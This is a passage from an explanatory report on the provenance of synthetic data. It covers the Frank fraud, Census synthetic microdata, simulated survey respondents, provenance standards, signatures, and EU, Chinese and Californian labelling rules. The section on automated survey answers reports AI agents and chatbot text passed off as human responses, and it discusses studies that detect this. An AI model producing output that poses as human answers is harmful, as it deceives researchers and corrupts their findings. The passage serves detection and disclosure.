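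Simple external checks would have worked better. If Acxiom had been allowed to email 100 addresses chosen at random from the list, about two messages would have failed for a normal customer list, compared with about 72 at the delivery rate JPMorgan saw in 2022. The synthetic file of August 2021 may have had a different rate, but most messages to invented addresses would probably have failed. Counting the accounts in Frank's own database would have been more direct. Vovor ran such a report on 2 August, the day he refused to make the file, and it showed about 300,000 accounts.

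Privacy was a reasonable ground for withholding four million students' details from a prospective buyer, but it meant that the bank had to rely on a summary of rows it could not see. A neutral checker can solve this problem, but only if it is asked to find out where the records came from.

At trial, the prosecution could trace the files without a watermark because other people had kept copies. A government witness compared the spreadsheets Frank had given to JPMorgan with those the defendants had obtained from American Student List, Enformion and Kapelner. This comparison, together with the text messages and invoices, connected each file to its source. However, assembling those copies took a criminal investigation, and the bank had already paid by then.

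### What the FCA's expert group suggests

A bank that generates data for its own use can trace it more easily, because it can record the data's origin as it goes. The FCA's expert group wants firms to keep an unbroken chain of evidence for every decision, change and check, from the first plans for a dataset to the use of any model trained on it. Data specialists call this lineage. The group prefers software that logs versions and changes automatically, because people leave gaps when they keep these records by hand.

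The group also suggests that each dataset's metadata (the descriptive information stored with the data) include the original purpose and assumptions, the people responsible, the method and the reasons for choosing it, and the known limitations. For the table with 9,000 extra frauds, a note that the fraud rate is ten times too high would prevent the analyst's mistake, as long as the note stayed with the file.

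The group suggests that firms decide at the outset who generates the data, who validates it and who oversees both. The report calls these arrangements "ownership", mostly meaning responsibility for the work rather than legal title to the records. If a supplier generates the data, the contract should assign the same roles. Agreements may also limit how a recipient uses a dataset and for how long, because synthetic records reflect customers' behaviour at the time of generation and become outdated.

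The firm validates synthetic data at several points. Before testing starts, it confirms that the generation method suits the purpose. Before a model goes into use, it checks that the synthetic data has improved the model without adding unintended risks. Comparing averages and correlations with those of the real data takes little effort and catches crude errors, such as a column on the wrong scale. It can miss complicated patterns in transactions, so the group also suggests the utility test described earlier, which uses real records. Some members have found that models trained on synthetic data rely too heavily on a few columns, which can be a sign that the generator has lost some of the variety in the original data.

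Firms need to test privacy separately, and no single measure captures it. The group suggests that firms simulate attacks on their own data. In a membership inference attack, for example, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular customer's record was in the generator's training data. Where feasible, independent reviewers can make a firm's assurances more credible.

None of the report's five chapters mentions watermarking. They concern organisations that know their data is synthetic and want to manage it well, and keeping records is a sensible way to do that. Records do much less once a file has left the firm, since a recipient can discard the metadata and keep the rows, and they don't expose someone who conceals that data is synthetic. The group's most relevant advice on concealment is that firms find out how and why their source data was collected, which it suggests as a precaution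 against bias. A buyer who asked Frank those questions could also have asked for the sign-up dates of the four million students it claimed to have.

The report is advisory. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent the FCA's views or indicate future policy. A bank can therefore ignore it without breaking any regulation, though data protection law and the FCA's existing rules still apply to synthetic data projects. When the FCA asked the industry about synthetic data in 2022, 31% of respondents wanted it to produce guidelines, standards or a governance framework, although the FCA had not asked about these directly. The expert group closed with this report, its second.

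### Selling the same table twice

Banks and data companies also sell synthetic tables. Data exchanges such as AWS Data Exchange and Ali Data Market let a seller license the same table to many buyers, each of whom receives a complete copy. Suppose a payments company spends $400,000 on a generator and licenses its output to 40 banks for $20,000 each. One of those banks could resell the file for $5,000 and profit on every copy after the fourth, because copying costs almost nothing and the payments company has already paid for the generator. The payments company loses $20,000 each time a buyer takes a resold copy instead of a license.

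To enforce its contracts, the company must find the copy, show that the rows are its own, and show which licence was broken. If the reseller has not changed the rows, the company can easily show they are its own by comparing them with its stored original, much as the government's witness did in the Frank trial. Thousands of payments that match to the cent and the second will not be a coincidence. But the match shows which of the 40 banks resold the file only if each copy carried its own hidden code, as in the hospital example.

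*TableMark*, the scheme for sellers of synthetic tables mentioned earlier, assumes that a buyer who resells copies without permission knows how the scheme works but has neither the seller's secret key nor the original table. It also assumes the buyer won't damage the data much while trying to remove the mark, because the copies have to suit customers with varied needs. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who resells on an open exchange. They fit less well if the buyer has a single customer who needs only the times and amounts of payments, because the buyer can then delete every other column, which may remove much of the mark.

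The scheme also handles only a single table, with linked tables left for future work. This limitation matters more in finance than in many other fields because a bank usually keeps customers, accounts and transactions in separate tables. Marking the customer table would not protect a transaction table sold separately.

*TableMark* calls the resale of synthetic tables by buyers an urgent problem, but its introduction supports this only with the low cost of copying and gives no case or estimate of how often it happens. The argument is plausible, since the same incentive exists for software and films. Without an estimate, though, sellers have little evidence to help them decide how much accuracy to give up for a stronger watermark.

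The Frank case includes a documented example of something close to resale, though the records were real. Javice bought a list from one company, had data from another added to it, and passed it to JPMorgan as her own company's customers. The court documents do not mention whether her contracts with the two sellers allowed her to pass the records on, and the charges were about deceiving the bank, not the sellers' rights.

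A seller could try to measure resale by giving each buyer a distinguishable copy and watching the exchanges for matches, but this would count only copies offered publicly. It would miss a sale to a bank that bought a copied table privately and trained a fraud model on it, because the bank would have no reason to show anyone the rows.

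## Social science: synthetic microdata and simulated survey answers

The US Census Bureau releases synthetic records covering about 783,000 people. Unlike Javice, who passed off invented customers as real ones, it tells users the records are synthetic and urges them not to publish a result until its staff have repeated the analysis on the real data. Social scientists now also use survey answers written by language models, a newer kind of synthetic data. Some researchers simulate respondents openly, but some paid survey respondents submit a model's answers as their own.

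### Checking synthetic records against real ones

Microdata are records of individual people or firms, rather than published totals and averages. The U.S. Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta (SSB) is based on the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which asks American households about their work, income and benefits. According to the bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, staff linked answers from nine rounds of the survey, dated 1984 to 2008, to the same people's tax and Social Security records. They could not release the linked file for confidentiality reasons, so they released a synthetic version.

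Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, describe how the bureau made it. For each variable in turn, staff fitted a statistical model to the confidential data, then filled the column with random draws from the model's predictions. The draws for each record depended on the synthetic values it already had. If education came before earnings, for instance, a record's synthetic education would help determine its synthetic earnings, keeping the two consistent. Staff ran the whole process four times and released four files. An analyst runs the same calculation on all four and uses the differences between the results to estimate how much uncertainty the synthesis has added.

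Users can hardly miss that the data are synthetic, because the word is in the product's name and they must apply for the files, describing a project and listing the variables it needs. The bureau also supplies a citation with the version number and suggests an acknowledgement that authors can use to tell readers they first ran the analysis on synthetic data. There is also a codebook that software can read.

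To have a result checked, a user writes a program in the statistics package SAS or Stata and gets it to run on the synthetic files. U.S. Census Bureau staff then run the same program on the confidential data, make sure the output doesn't expose anyone, and email it to the user. This service, called validation, already existed in 2012, according to an archived bureau page. The bureau introduced a new process in July 2024, and its current page, last revised in July 2025, still offers free validation as resources permit. A simple request can take as little as seven business days.

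Stanley and Totty, who both work for the bureau, measured how much difference validation makes by running many analyses of earnings on both the synthetic and the confidential data. The median gap between the two results was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as averages, and 24% for regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others. The regression estimates had the same sign 79% of the time and led to the same statistical conclusion 63% of the time. When the conclusions differed, the relationship was almost always statistically significant in the confidential data but not in the synthetic data. A researcher who skipped validation would therefore be more likely to miss a real effect than to report a false one.

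Some of the errors are predictable. If a researcher adds outside information to the file, such as each state's minimum wage, the relationship between that information and the synthetic earnings will be distorted because the bureau's models never included it. Studies of how a person's earnings change over time also give poor results, probably because the staff modelled each year's earnings rather than the change from the year before. Stanley and Totty expect newer methods to do better than the SSB, whose design dates from 2003.

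### Openly simulated respondents

In the simplest simulations, a researcher describes a person to a language model, asks how that person would answer a question, and repeats this for thousands of descriptions. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, see some value in using such answers to find faults in a questionnaire before real people receive it. But they consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when vendors sell them as a full replacement for human respondents.

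A digital twin is a more ambitious version that imitates one particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, started from a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as background, personality and economic preferences. They created each twin by giving a language model all of one person's answers. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 took part in all, and put the same questions to the twins. The researchers compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

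Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the twin answers 3, the accuracy is 0.75. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
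| Nothing (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of extra answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is weak. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as inaccurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. Creating more twins would not help much, because their errors are mostly in the same direction and do not cancel out.

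Simulations may do better at comparing whole countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small language models from 2024 to simulate respondents to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a profile with three demographic facts raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain. However, averaging the real results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than either model. Both models are far weaker than today's best, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones.

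### Automated answers passed off as human

People who take paid online surveys have a financial reason to let software do it for them. DCSS's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. His experiment showed that such agents can work, but it did not measure how many people use them.

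Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, and his colleagues tried to measure this in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms. They checked automatically for signs of an AI agent in the software environment and used six behavioural indicators as a second test. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and in 1% or less on every other platform.

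Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a pilot, the automatic check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but with only 124 human surveys, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the detections outside MTurk might all be mistakes. Prolific funded the study and developed the check. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, objects that Prolific has not made the check available for outside researchers to test.

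*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of an automated answer. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases: a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a survey platform. The distinction is useful, although Gordon is one of the co-authors and the journal to which they submitted the reply rejected it. A researcher studying people's opinions might exclude all three, while a platform that wants to block bots might ignore the person with a chatbot.

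Participants who submit AI-written answers may be the more common problem. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 participants on Prolific in mid-2025 to find answers that were too long for the number of keys pressed. About 9% of participants had submitted text that they probably got from AI or another outside source. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to the researchers' own lab, including a respondent's statement that it did not experience confusion the way humans do.

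Discarding poor answers won't solve this. The responses that Gordon's team flagged were mostly low-quality and looked like they came from older, scripted bots. But when the team had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots scored better than humans on nearly all measures. In the keystroke study, the participants who had apparently outsourced their answers also outperformed the others. A researcher who keeps only careful, consistent answers may therefore remove inattentive people and keep the chatbots.

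### What researchers must disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its ethics code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) does not count AI-generated cases as participants and requires researchers to identify them as AI-generated. Researchers should not call such data a poll or a survey. If a sample mixes human and simulated responses, they must say so, explain how they generated the simulated ones and state how many came from humans.

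A task force commissioned by AAPOR (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues) drafted some of this wording. It also recommends reporting the details others would need to reproduce a study, including the model's version, the prompts, the dates of use and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. In its sample statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses, the task force explains that no margin of error can be calculated. Otherwise, a reader who saw the figure 500 might assume the precision of a random sample of 500 people.

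The International Chamber of Commerce and the industry association Esomar have a similar code for market researchers. ICC/Esomar (2025) also requires researchers to tell respondents at the start if a simulated person is asking the questions.

These rules work only if researchers know which answers AI produced. A researcher who unknowingly pays for automated answers will report them as human. AAPOR requires researchers to describe their quality checks, including any screening for bots, or to state that they made none, so readers can at least judge how likely this mistake is.

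### A finding without a data trail

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on how an AI tool had affected scientists at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams using the tool had supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to the paper, as Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes, although no journal had published it.

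Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, took concerns about it to MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and it asked the online archive arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv later removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note to *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an episode of the podcast Good on Paper about the paper.

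MIT has not published the details of its review, because of student privacy laws and its own policy. Its statement does not establish whether someone invented the data, altered real records or used a program to generate them. In any of these cases, readers cannot rely on the finding without a credible source for the data. The 44% figure depended entirely on records from a laboratory that the paper did not name, so readers could not ask the laboratory about the records or check them against another copy.

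Economists often keep a company's name secret, and confidentiality alone did not prevent the paper from being checked. SSB users can't see the tax records behind their results either, but the Census Bureau holds those records and will run users' programs on them. An independent body could do the same for company data, but it would have to confirm with the company that the records were genuine, because repeating the calculations on an invented file would reproduce the invented result.

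### When tracing and privacy conflict

Anyone who merges survey files needs to be able to tell which rows are simulated. Suppose a researcher combines 9,000 human answers with 1,000 simulated ones whose average is 0.35 standard deviations too high. The combined average will be 0.035 standard deviations too high, which is 3.5 times the standard error of 0.01 that the researcher would report for 10,000 answers. In a sample of 1,000 with the same mixture, the error would be about as large as the standard error.

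A researcher can't use the total number of human responses, which AAPOR requires, to remove the simulated rows. The file needs a column that identifies those rows, and the column has to stay in every copy, because a handful of answers on a scale from 1 to 7 would leave little room for a watermark.

Reproducing a result requires the same release of the data. The tax records behind version 6.0 of the SSB end in 2011 and those behind version 7.0 in 2014, so the same program may give different results on each. With simulated respondents, the prompts and the model's name may not be enough, because companies update their models without notice, so it is safer to save the answers. Wang did not fix the random seed in most runs, so repeating them would produce somewhat different answers. But the published files include the raw answers paired with the human data, so anyone can check the analysis. If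 an agency gave every applicant a slightly different copy of a dataset to trace leaks, results would be harder to reproduce, because two researchers could run the same program and get different results.

The sharpest conflict is between a complete record of how the data was made and the privacy of the people behind it. Stanley and Totty write that the Census Bureau withheld many details of its models so that nobody could reconstruct the confidential records or link the synthetic ones to the real SIPP answers, which are also public. One technique the bureau used, the Bayesian bootstrap, fills in a value by drawing from values that real people reported. A full log would show whose record supplied each value. It would give an auditor ideal evidence of origin, but publishing it would defeat the purpose of synthetic data.

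Digital twins have the same problem, because the prompt that creates a twin contains a real person's answers. Publishing the exact prompts would help others reproduce the study, but hundreds of answers about one person's income, religion, politics and personality could let an acquaintance recognise that person. ICC/Esomar requires researchers to prevent identification by this kind of inference, even when someone uses AI. The AAPOR task force lets researchers describe a prompt in general terms if they can't share it, and leave an item blank, with an explanation, if disclosure would endanger confidentiality. Twins also raise a problem of consent, because people who took a survey may not expect researchers to use their answers to build simulated respondents, as the Insights Association's *Code in Action* warns.

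As a compromise, Peng and colleagues published their data with a code number for each twin but withheld the Prolific account numbers that connect the twins to people. Other researchers can repeat the calculations and test new ways of building twins on the same answers, but only the original team can invite the same people back for another study.

Watermarks can create a similar conflict. Cui and Bi note that each marked row should sometimes stay close to its original, so that someone can later link the two and add new information. If the originals are confidential records of real people, an intruder who already knows part of a record could use the same closeness to find the matching row.

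The validation service does not publish the confidential records, but it still poses a privacy risk. Each result that Census staff release reveals a little about the real data, and enough precise results could together expose individuals. The bureau therefore limits how much output it will validate for each project. Stanley and Totty also describe a verification server, which would report only how similar the synthetic and confidential results are. This would usually reveal less, but a researcher who learned that the two were far apart would still not know the correct figure.

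## Documentation, signatures and the laws that require them

The Census Bureau tells users of its synthetic files who made them, which survey they came from and which version they are. The stroke table on Kaggle came with none of this. Documentation can show things that no test on the rows can, such as whether the hospital in the invented example had the right to train a generator on its patients' records. But anyone can copy the table without the documentation.

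### What a full record contains

Under the UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections*, publishers need only put the word "synthetic" in the title, describe the data briefly, give the date of generation and a contact address (preferably a shared mailbox), and cite any real data, models and research they used. Even this much documentation would have given Gibson and Barnett a date and a source to check.

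A fuller record lets other people test its claims. The hospital's might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and contact | Synthetic Diabetes Readmissions, version 1.0; data office mailbox |
| Source data | Records of 40,000 diabetes patients, 2018–2023 |
| Legal basis | Research in the public interest; ethics approval 24-117 |
| Generator and version | TabSyn, public code as of 3 February 2025, trained by the contractor |
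| Settings | 18 denoising steps; random seed on file at the hospital |
| Date generated | 14 March 2025 |
| Privacy protection | No formal guarantee; a simulated membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.51 |
| Permitted uses | Research and software testing by three named licensees; no sharing, no clinical decisions |
| Later edits | 15 March 2025: 412 contradictory rows replaced with new draws |
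| File | 50,000 rows; hash and signature supplied separately |

Analysts can see from the source entry that the 50,000 rows contain information about only 40,000 people, so a margin of error calculated from 50,000 would be too small. The legal basis matters because training a generator on patient records is itself a use of personal data, even if the output describes nobody. The settings allow the contractor to test the record by generating the rows again with the stored model, the seed and the same software, then comparing them with the release, apart from the 412 replacements. The hospital should keep the seed and the trained model private, because together they would let an outsider recreate the licensed table.

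The list of edits has to be updated as the data moves. If the software company rounds the blood sugar values and passes the table to a subcontractor, the original record no longer describes the file accurately. This is one reason the FCA's expert group prefers automatic logs. Records also need to stay current because, according to the World Economic Forum, developers who can't tell which rows are synthetic may unknowingly train AI on them. This increases the risk of model collapse, a decline in performance caused by too much synthetic training data.

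### Three formats for the record

Software can search and compare records more easily when the records share a format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published one, PROV, in 2013. It describes a dataset's history in terms of entities (such as files), activities that use or produce them, and agents responsible for the activities. In the hospital's case, a training run used the patient records and produced a trained generator, and the contractor was responsible for the run. Sampling then used the generator to produce the table. A program can follow these links back from the table to the patient records. PROV defines how to write the links but not which facts to include, so a valid record can omit the legal basis. FHIR, a standard that hospitals use to exchange patient records, bases its own provenance entries on PROV.

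Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, helps machine-learning software find and load datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, licence, creator, files and columns, and can include a hash of each file. The format has spread widely because Kaggle and other large hosting sites generate the files automatically. But a site can fill in only what the uploader has supplied, and the stroke table's history remained undocumented after Kaggle began supporting Croissant.

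The Data Provenance Standards are the closest match to the hospital's record. *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023) lists eight of them: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset also has a unique ID for its record. Some entries may be too coarse for synthetic tables. CMSWire gives "machine-generated" as an example of a generation method, which would describe both TabSyn and a simple script that invents names.

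Evidence that anyone uses these standards comes mostly from the companies behind them. IBM helped write them and tested them in its data clearance process, which sets rules for using and reusing data. In March 2025, OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a committee to turn version 1.0.0 into a formal technical standard, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Lisa Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the committee, compares data to a supply chain for AI models and calls for more automation (Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). This evidence shows that large technology companies are interested, but it doesn't show how many datasets have such a record.

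OASIS Open's *Call for Participation* describes tags for whole databases, tables and single columns. A column tag would suit a table in which only the blood sugar values are synthetic. It would not help with a survey that mixes human and simulated answers, because every column contains both.

### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single character changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a given hash, and trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the hash of a buyer's file matches the one in the record, the buyer can therefore be confident that it is the file the record describes.

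The match does not show who wrote the record. A broker could alter the table, compute a new hash and put it in a new record. A digital signature prevents this by linking the hash to a named party:

1. The hospital creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues a certificate that links the public key to the hospital's name.
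3. The hospital computes the hash of the table and uses its private key to produce a signature for that hash.
4. It sends the table, the signature and the certificate to the university.
5. The university computes the hash of the file it has received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If the signature is valid, the file has not changed since someone with the hospital's private key signed it. A time-stamping service can also sign the file's hash together with the current time, which shows that the file existed by then. This would help the hospital in a dispute with the software company over whose version came first.

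A signature shows who vouched for a dataset, but not whether its contents are true. Frank could have signed its list of 4,265,085 customers with a genuine key, and the signature would have been valid whether or not the customers existed. It might have been useful in court as evidence that Frank vouched for the list.

Signatures also break easily. If an analyst changes one blood sugar value from 7.1 to 7.2, the signature no longer matches, and the failed check does not show whether one cell changed or all of them. Even opening the table in a spreadsheet program and saving it again can break the match, because the program may write 7.10 as 7.1. Exporting the table to a new file usually drops the signature. The broker in the example can remove it without technical skill by saving 20,000 rows under new column names, and its customers see an ordinary unsigned file.

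The hospital could make the check less fragile by writing all values in a standard form and hashing each row separately. The broker's rows would then still match after it had sorted them, deleted some and renamed the columns. But if the hospital published the row hashes so that others could run the check, it would reveal the table's contents. With 100 possible ages, two sexes, 300 blood sugar readings, ten medications and two outcomes, only 1.2 million different rows are possible. A computer can hash all of them in seconds and see which ones are on the list. The hospital can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, but then nobody without the key can run the check.

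A few matching rows would prove little. If all 1.2 million combinations were equally common, a row from an unrelated table would match one of the hospital's about 4% of the time. The real rate would be higher, because some combinations are much more common than others. A match on all 20,000 rows would be decisive, but the broker could avoid such a match by rounding the blood sugar values, which would change most of the hashes.

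A watermark is in the values themselves, so it survives when someone renames the columns or exports the rows to a new file. Editing one cell hardly affects a detection score calculated from 20,000 rows. But the result is probabilistic, the test usually requires a secret key, and adding the watermark may alter the data. A signature does not alter the data, and anyone can check it with the public key. The two work well together because honest users can check the signature, and the hospital can look for the watermark in copies that have lost the signature.

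### Does the EU's marking rule cover tables?

The EU also combines signatures with watermarks. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form software can read and make it detectable as artificial. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

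The article does not mention tables. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat the article's list of four media as exhaustive, but define text broadly, as characters or numbers in a particular sequence that people can read and interpret. The hospital's table fits this definition fairly well, because a person can open it and read each row as a patient's age, medication and outcome. It also fits the aim of the rule, which is partly to protect people from deception, because the broker's customers think they are buying records of real patients.

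However, the guidelines exclude short sequences of numbers and any output that passes only between machines without people seeing it. A synthetic table that goes straight from a generator into a training program might therefore be exempt. The guidelines also exempt strictly technical output that stays inside a company and that only a limited group of staff will see. A bank's invented accounts for software testing might qualify, but a table licensed to three outside customers would not. Digital twins of people are covered if their output is text, but a survey answer given as a number from 1 to 7 is the kind of short output that the guidelines exclude.

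The guidelines' chapter on marking does not mention synthetic tables. The most natural reading is that a table released for people to read counts as text, but a provider could reasonably argue otherwise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even on that reading, the duty falls on the provider of the generator, not on whoever publishes the rows. The provider could be the contractor, or the hospital if it had the generator built and put it into service under its own name. A site such as Kaggle that only hosts the file has no duty to mark it, though the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks. Providers also don't have to go back and mark content generated before 2 August 2026, which includes the hospital's table.

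The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and other independent experts, describes how providers can comply. Signatories normally use two layers, signed and time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, argues that only C2PA, a system for attaching signed histories to media files, meets the code's metadata requirements (IPTC, 2026). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026), whose chatbots can generate tables of invented patients on request.

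It is unclear how the code would apply to such a table. People often exchange tables as CSV files, which have no standard place for metadata. For free-form text, which has the same problem, the code accepts a watermark alone and requires one only above 200 tokens (words or parts of words). But text watermarks usually work by steering the choice between similar words, and a column of blood sugar readings has no words to choose between. Researchers have designed watermarks for tables, but the guidelines do not require providers to use techniques that are not on the market, and they distinguish the accepted state of the art from experimental research. So even if the rule covers tables, a provider may be able to argue that no suitable technique exists yet.

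A mark that complies with the rule might also show only that AI generated the rows. The European Commission explains that the duty concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and that providers need not keep a full history. Such a mark could disprove the broker's claim that the patients are real, but it might not necessarily help the hospital prove that the table was its own or identify the customer who leaked it.

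### Documenting the data behind high-risk AI

Article 10 of the AI Act clearly covers tables, because it applies to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems in any format. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers' data management must cover matters such as where the data came from, what they assume it represents and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation they must write, including datasheets on the data's provenance and on how they obtained, selected and cleaned it. A company that trained a high-risk system on the hospital's table would need much of the information in the record above.

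Both provisions place the duty on the company that provides the AI system, not on the hospital. The company would have to ask the hospital for that information or make supplying it a condition of the licence. High-risk systems include AI in many medical devices and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The credit category excludes fraud detection, so a bank's fraud-detection model trained on 9,000 synthetic frauds would not be high-risk on that ground.

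These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A stroke calculator sold to private clinics as a medical device before August 2028 could therefore keep using a model trained on an undocumented table.

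The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must record why it would not. The Omnibus moved this rule from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI.

### China and California

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and "other information", which is broad enough to include a table of numbers. Providers of online services must add a visible label in specified cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata. If they find no hidden label but the uploader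 declares the content to be AI-generated, they must tell the public that it may be AI-generated. If they find neither a hidden label nor a declaration but detect signs of AI generation, they must label the content as suspected AI-generated.

A similar check might have prompted Kaggle to ask questions about the stroke table, although nobody has shown that AI produced it. The Chinese measures also prohibit people from maliciously removing, altering or forging labels. But the duty to label is aimed at online services, so a hospital that generates a table on its own computers and licenses it privately would probably not have to label it. Exporting the table to CSV would also remove the hidden label, as it removes a signature.

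California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to the public in California to publish a summary of the datasets they used to train it, including the sources or owners, the types of data and whether the datasets contain personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data generation. The law defines this as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics, which fairly describes what TabSyn does with patient records.

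A table of numbers is therefore covered if a developer trains a public generative system on it. The law does not require the hospital to label the table, and it does not apply to a model that only predicts strokes, because that model is not generative. Its definition of generative AI lists text, images, video and audio only as examples, so a company offering Californians an online generator of synthetic tables might also have to publish its sources.

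### Can institutions refuse undocumented data?

A dishonest seller can delete or invent a provenance record, so documentation alone may bind only people who would have been honest anyway. Recipients can help enforce it by refusing data without a record. "Unless you use a validated data set, you're not getting published, mate," Ritchie told Dominy. Ritchie would base his proposed register on the Five Safes, a framework he helped devise that asks whether the project is ethical, the researchers are qualified, the data has been independently validated, the storage is secure and the results are sound. Australia has written the framework into law.

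Refusing data that lacks a provenance record is an effective defence against deletion, because a seller then gains nothing by removing the record. *Scientific Reports* has already retracted papers because the authors could not show where their data came from, and Article 10 of the EU AI Act will create a similar requirement for high-risk AI.

Invented origins are harder to stop. Some researchers who used the stroke table gave it an origin, such as clinics in Bangladesh, and a journal that checked only whether the field was filled in would have accepted it. Acxiom checked Frank's customers in this way. The workflow suggested for Ritchie's register would protect stored data with a blockchain, a shared log that is very difficult to alter, but this would also preserve any false entries.

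To guard against a made-up record, the recipient has to check some part of it with someone else. An ethics committee can confirm an approval number, a certificate can link a signature to a real hospital, and a contractor with the stored model can regenerate the rows. The broker's offer would fail such a check, because a customer could ask which "leading teaching hospital" had supplied the records and then call the hospital.

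Refusing every dataset that lacks documents also turns away honest people with poor records. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 datasets a year, of which 50 have a false or unknown origin, and 40 of those 50 lack documents. If 200 of the other 950 also lack documents, the journal rejects five legitimate datasets for every bad one it stops. It can reject fewer legitimate datasets by giving authors time to find the missing information. The ten bad datasets with invented records still get through unless someone checks the records.

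Refusal also requires someone who is able to refuse. A company that buys the broker's 20,000 rows to train a model for its own use, outside the high-risk categories, may never have to show a journal or a regulator where the rows came from. If a copy turns up later without its record, the hospital can try to trace it only from the values in the data.

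## Watermarks added to a finished table

The owner adds a post-editing watermark by changing values in an existing table. The hospital in the invented example could have done this on the day the contractor delivered the 50,000 rows, without access to the generator. It could also have marked real records this way. Because the hospital would keep the unmarked version, it could measure exactly what the watermark had changed.

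### Nudging values into green intervals

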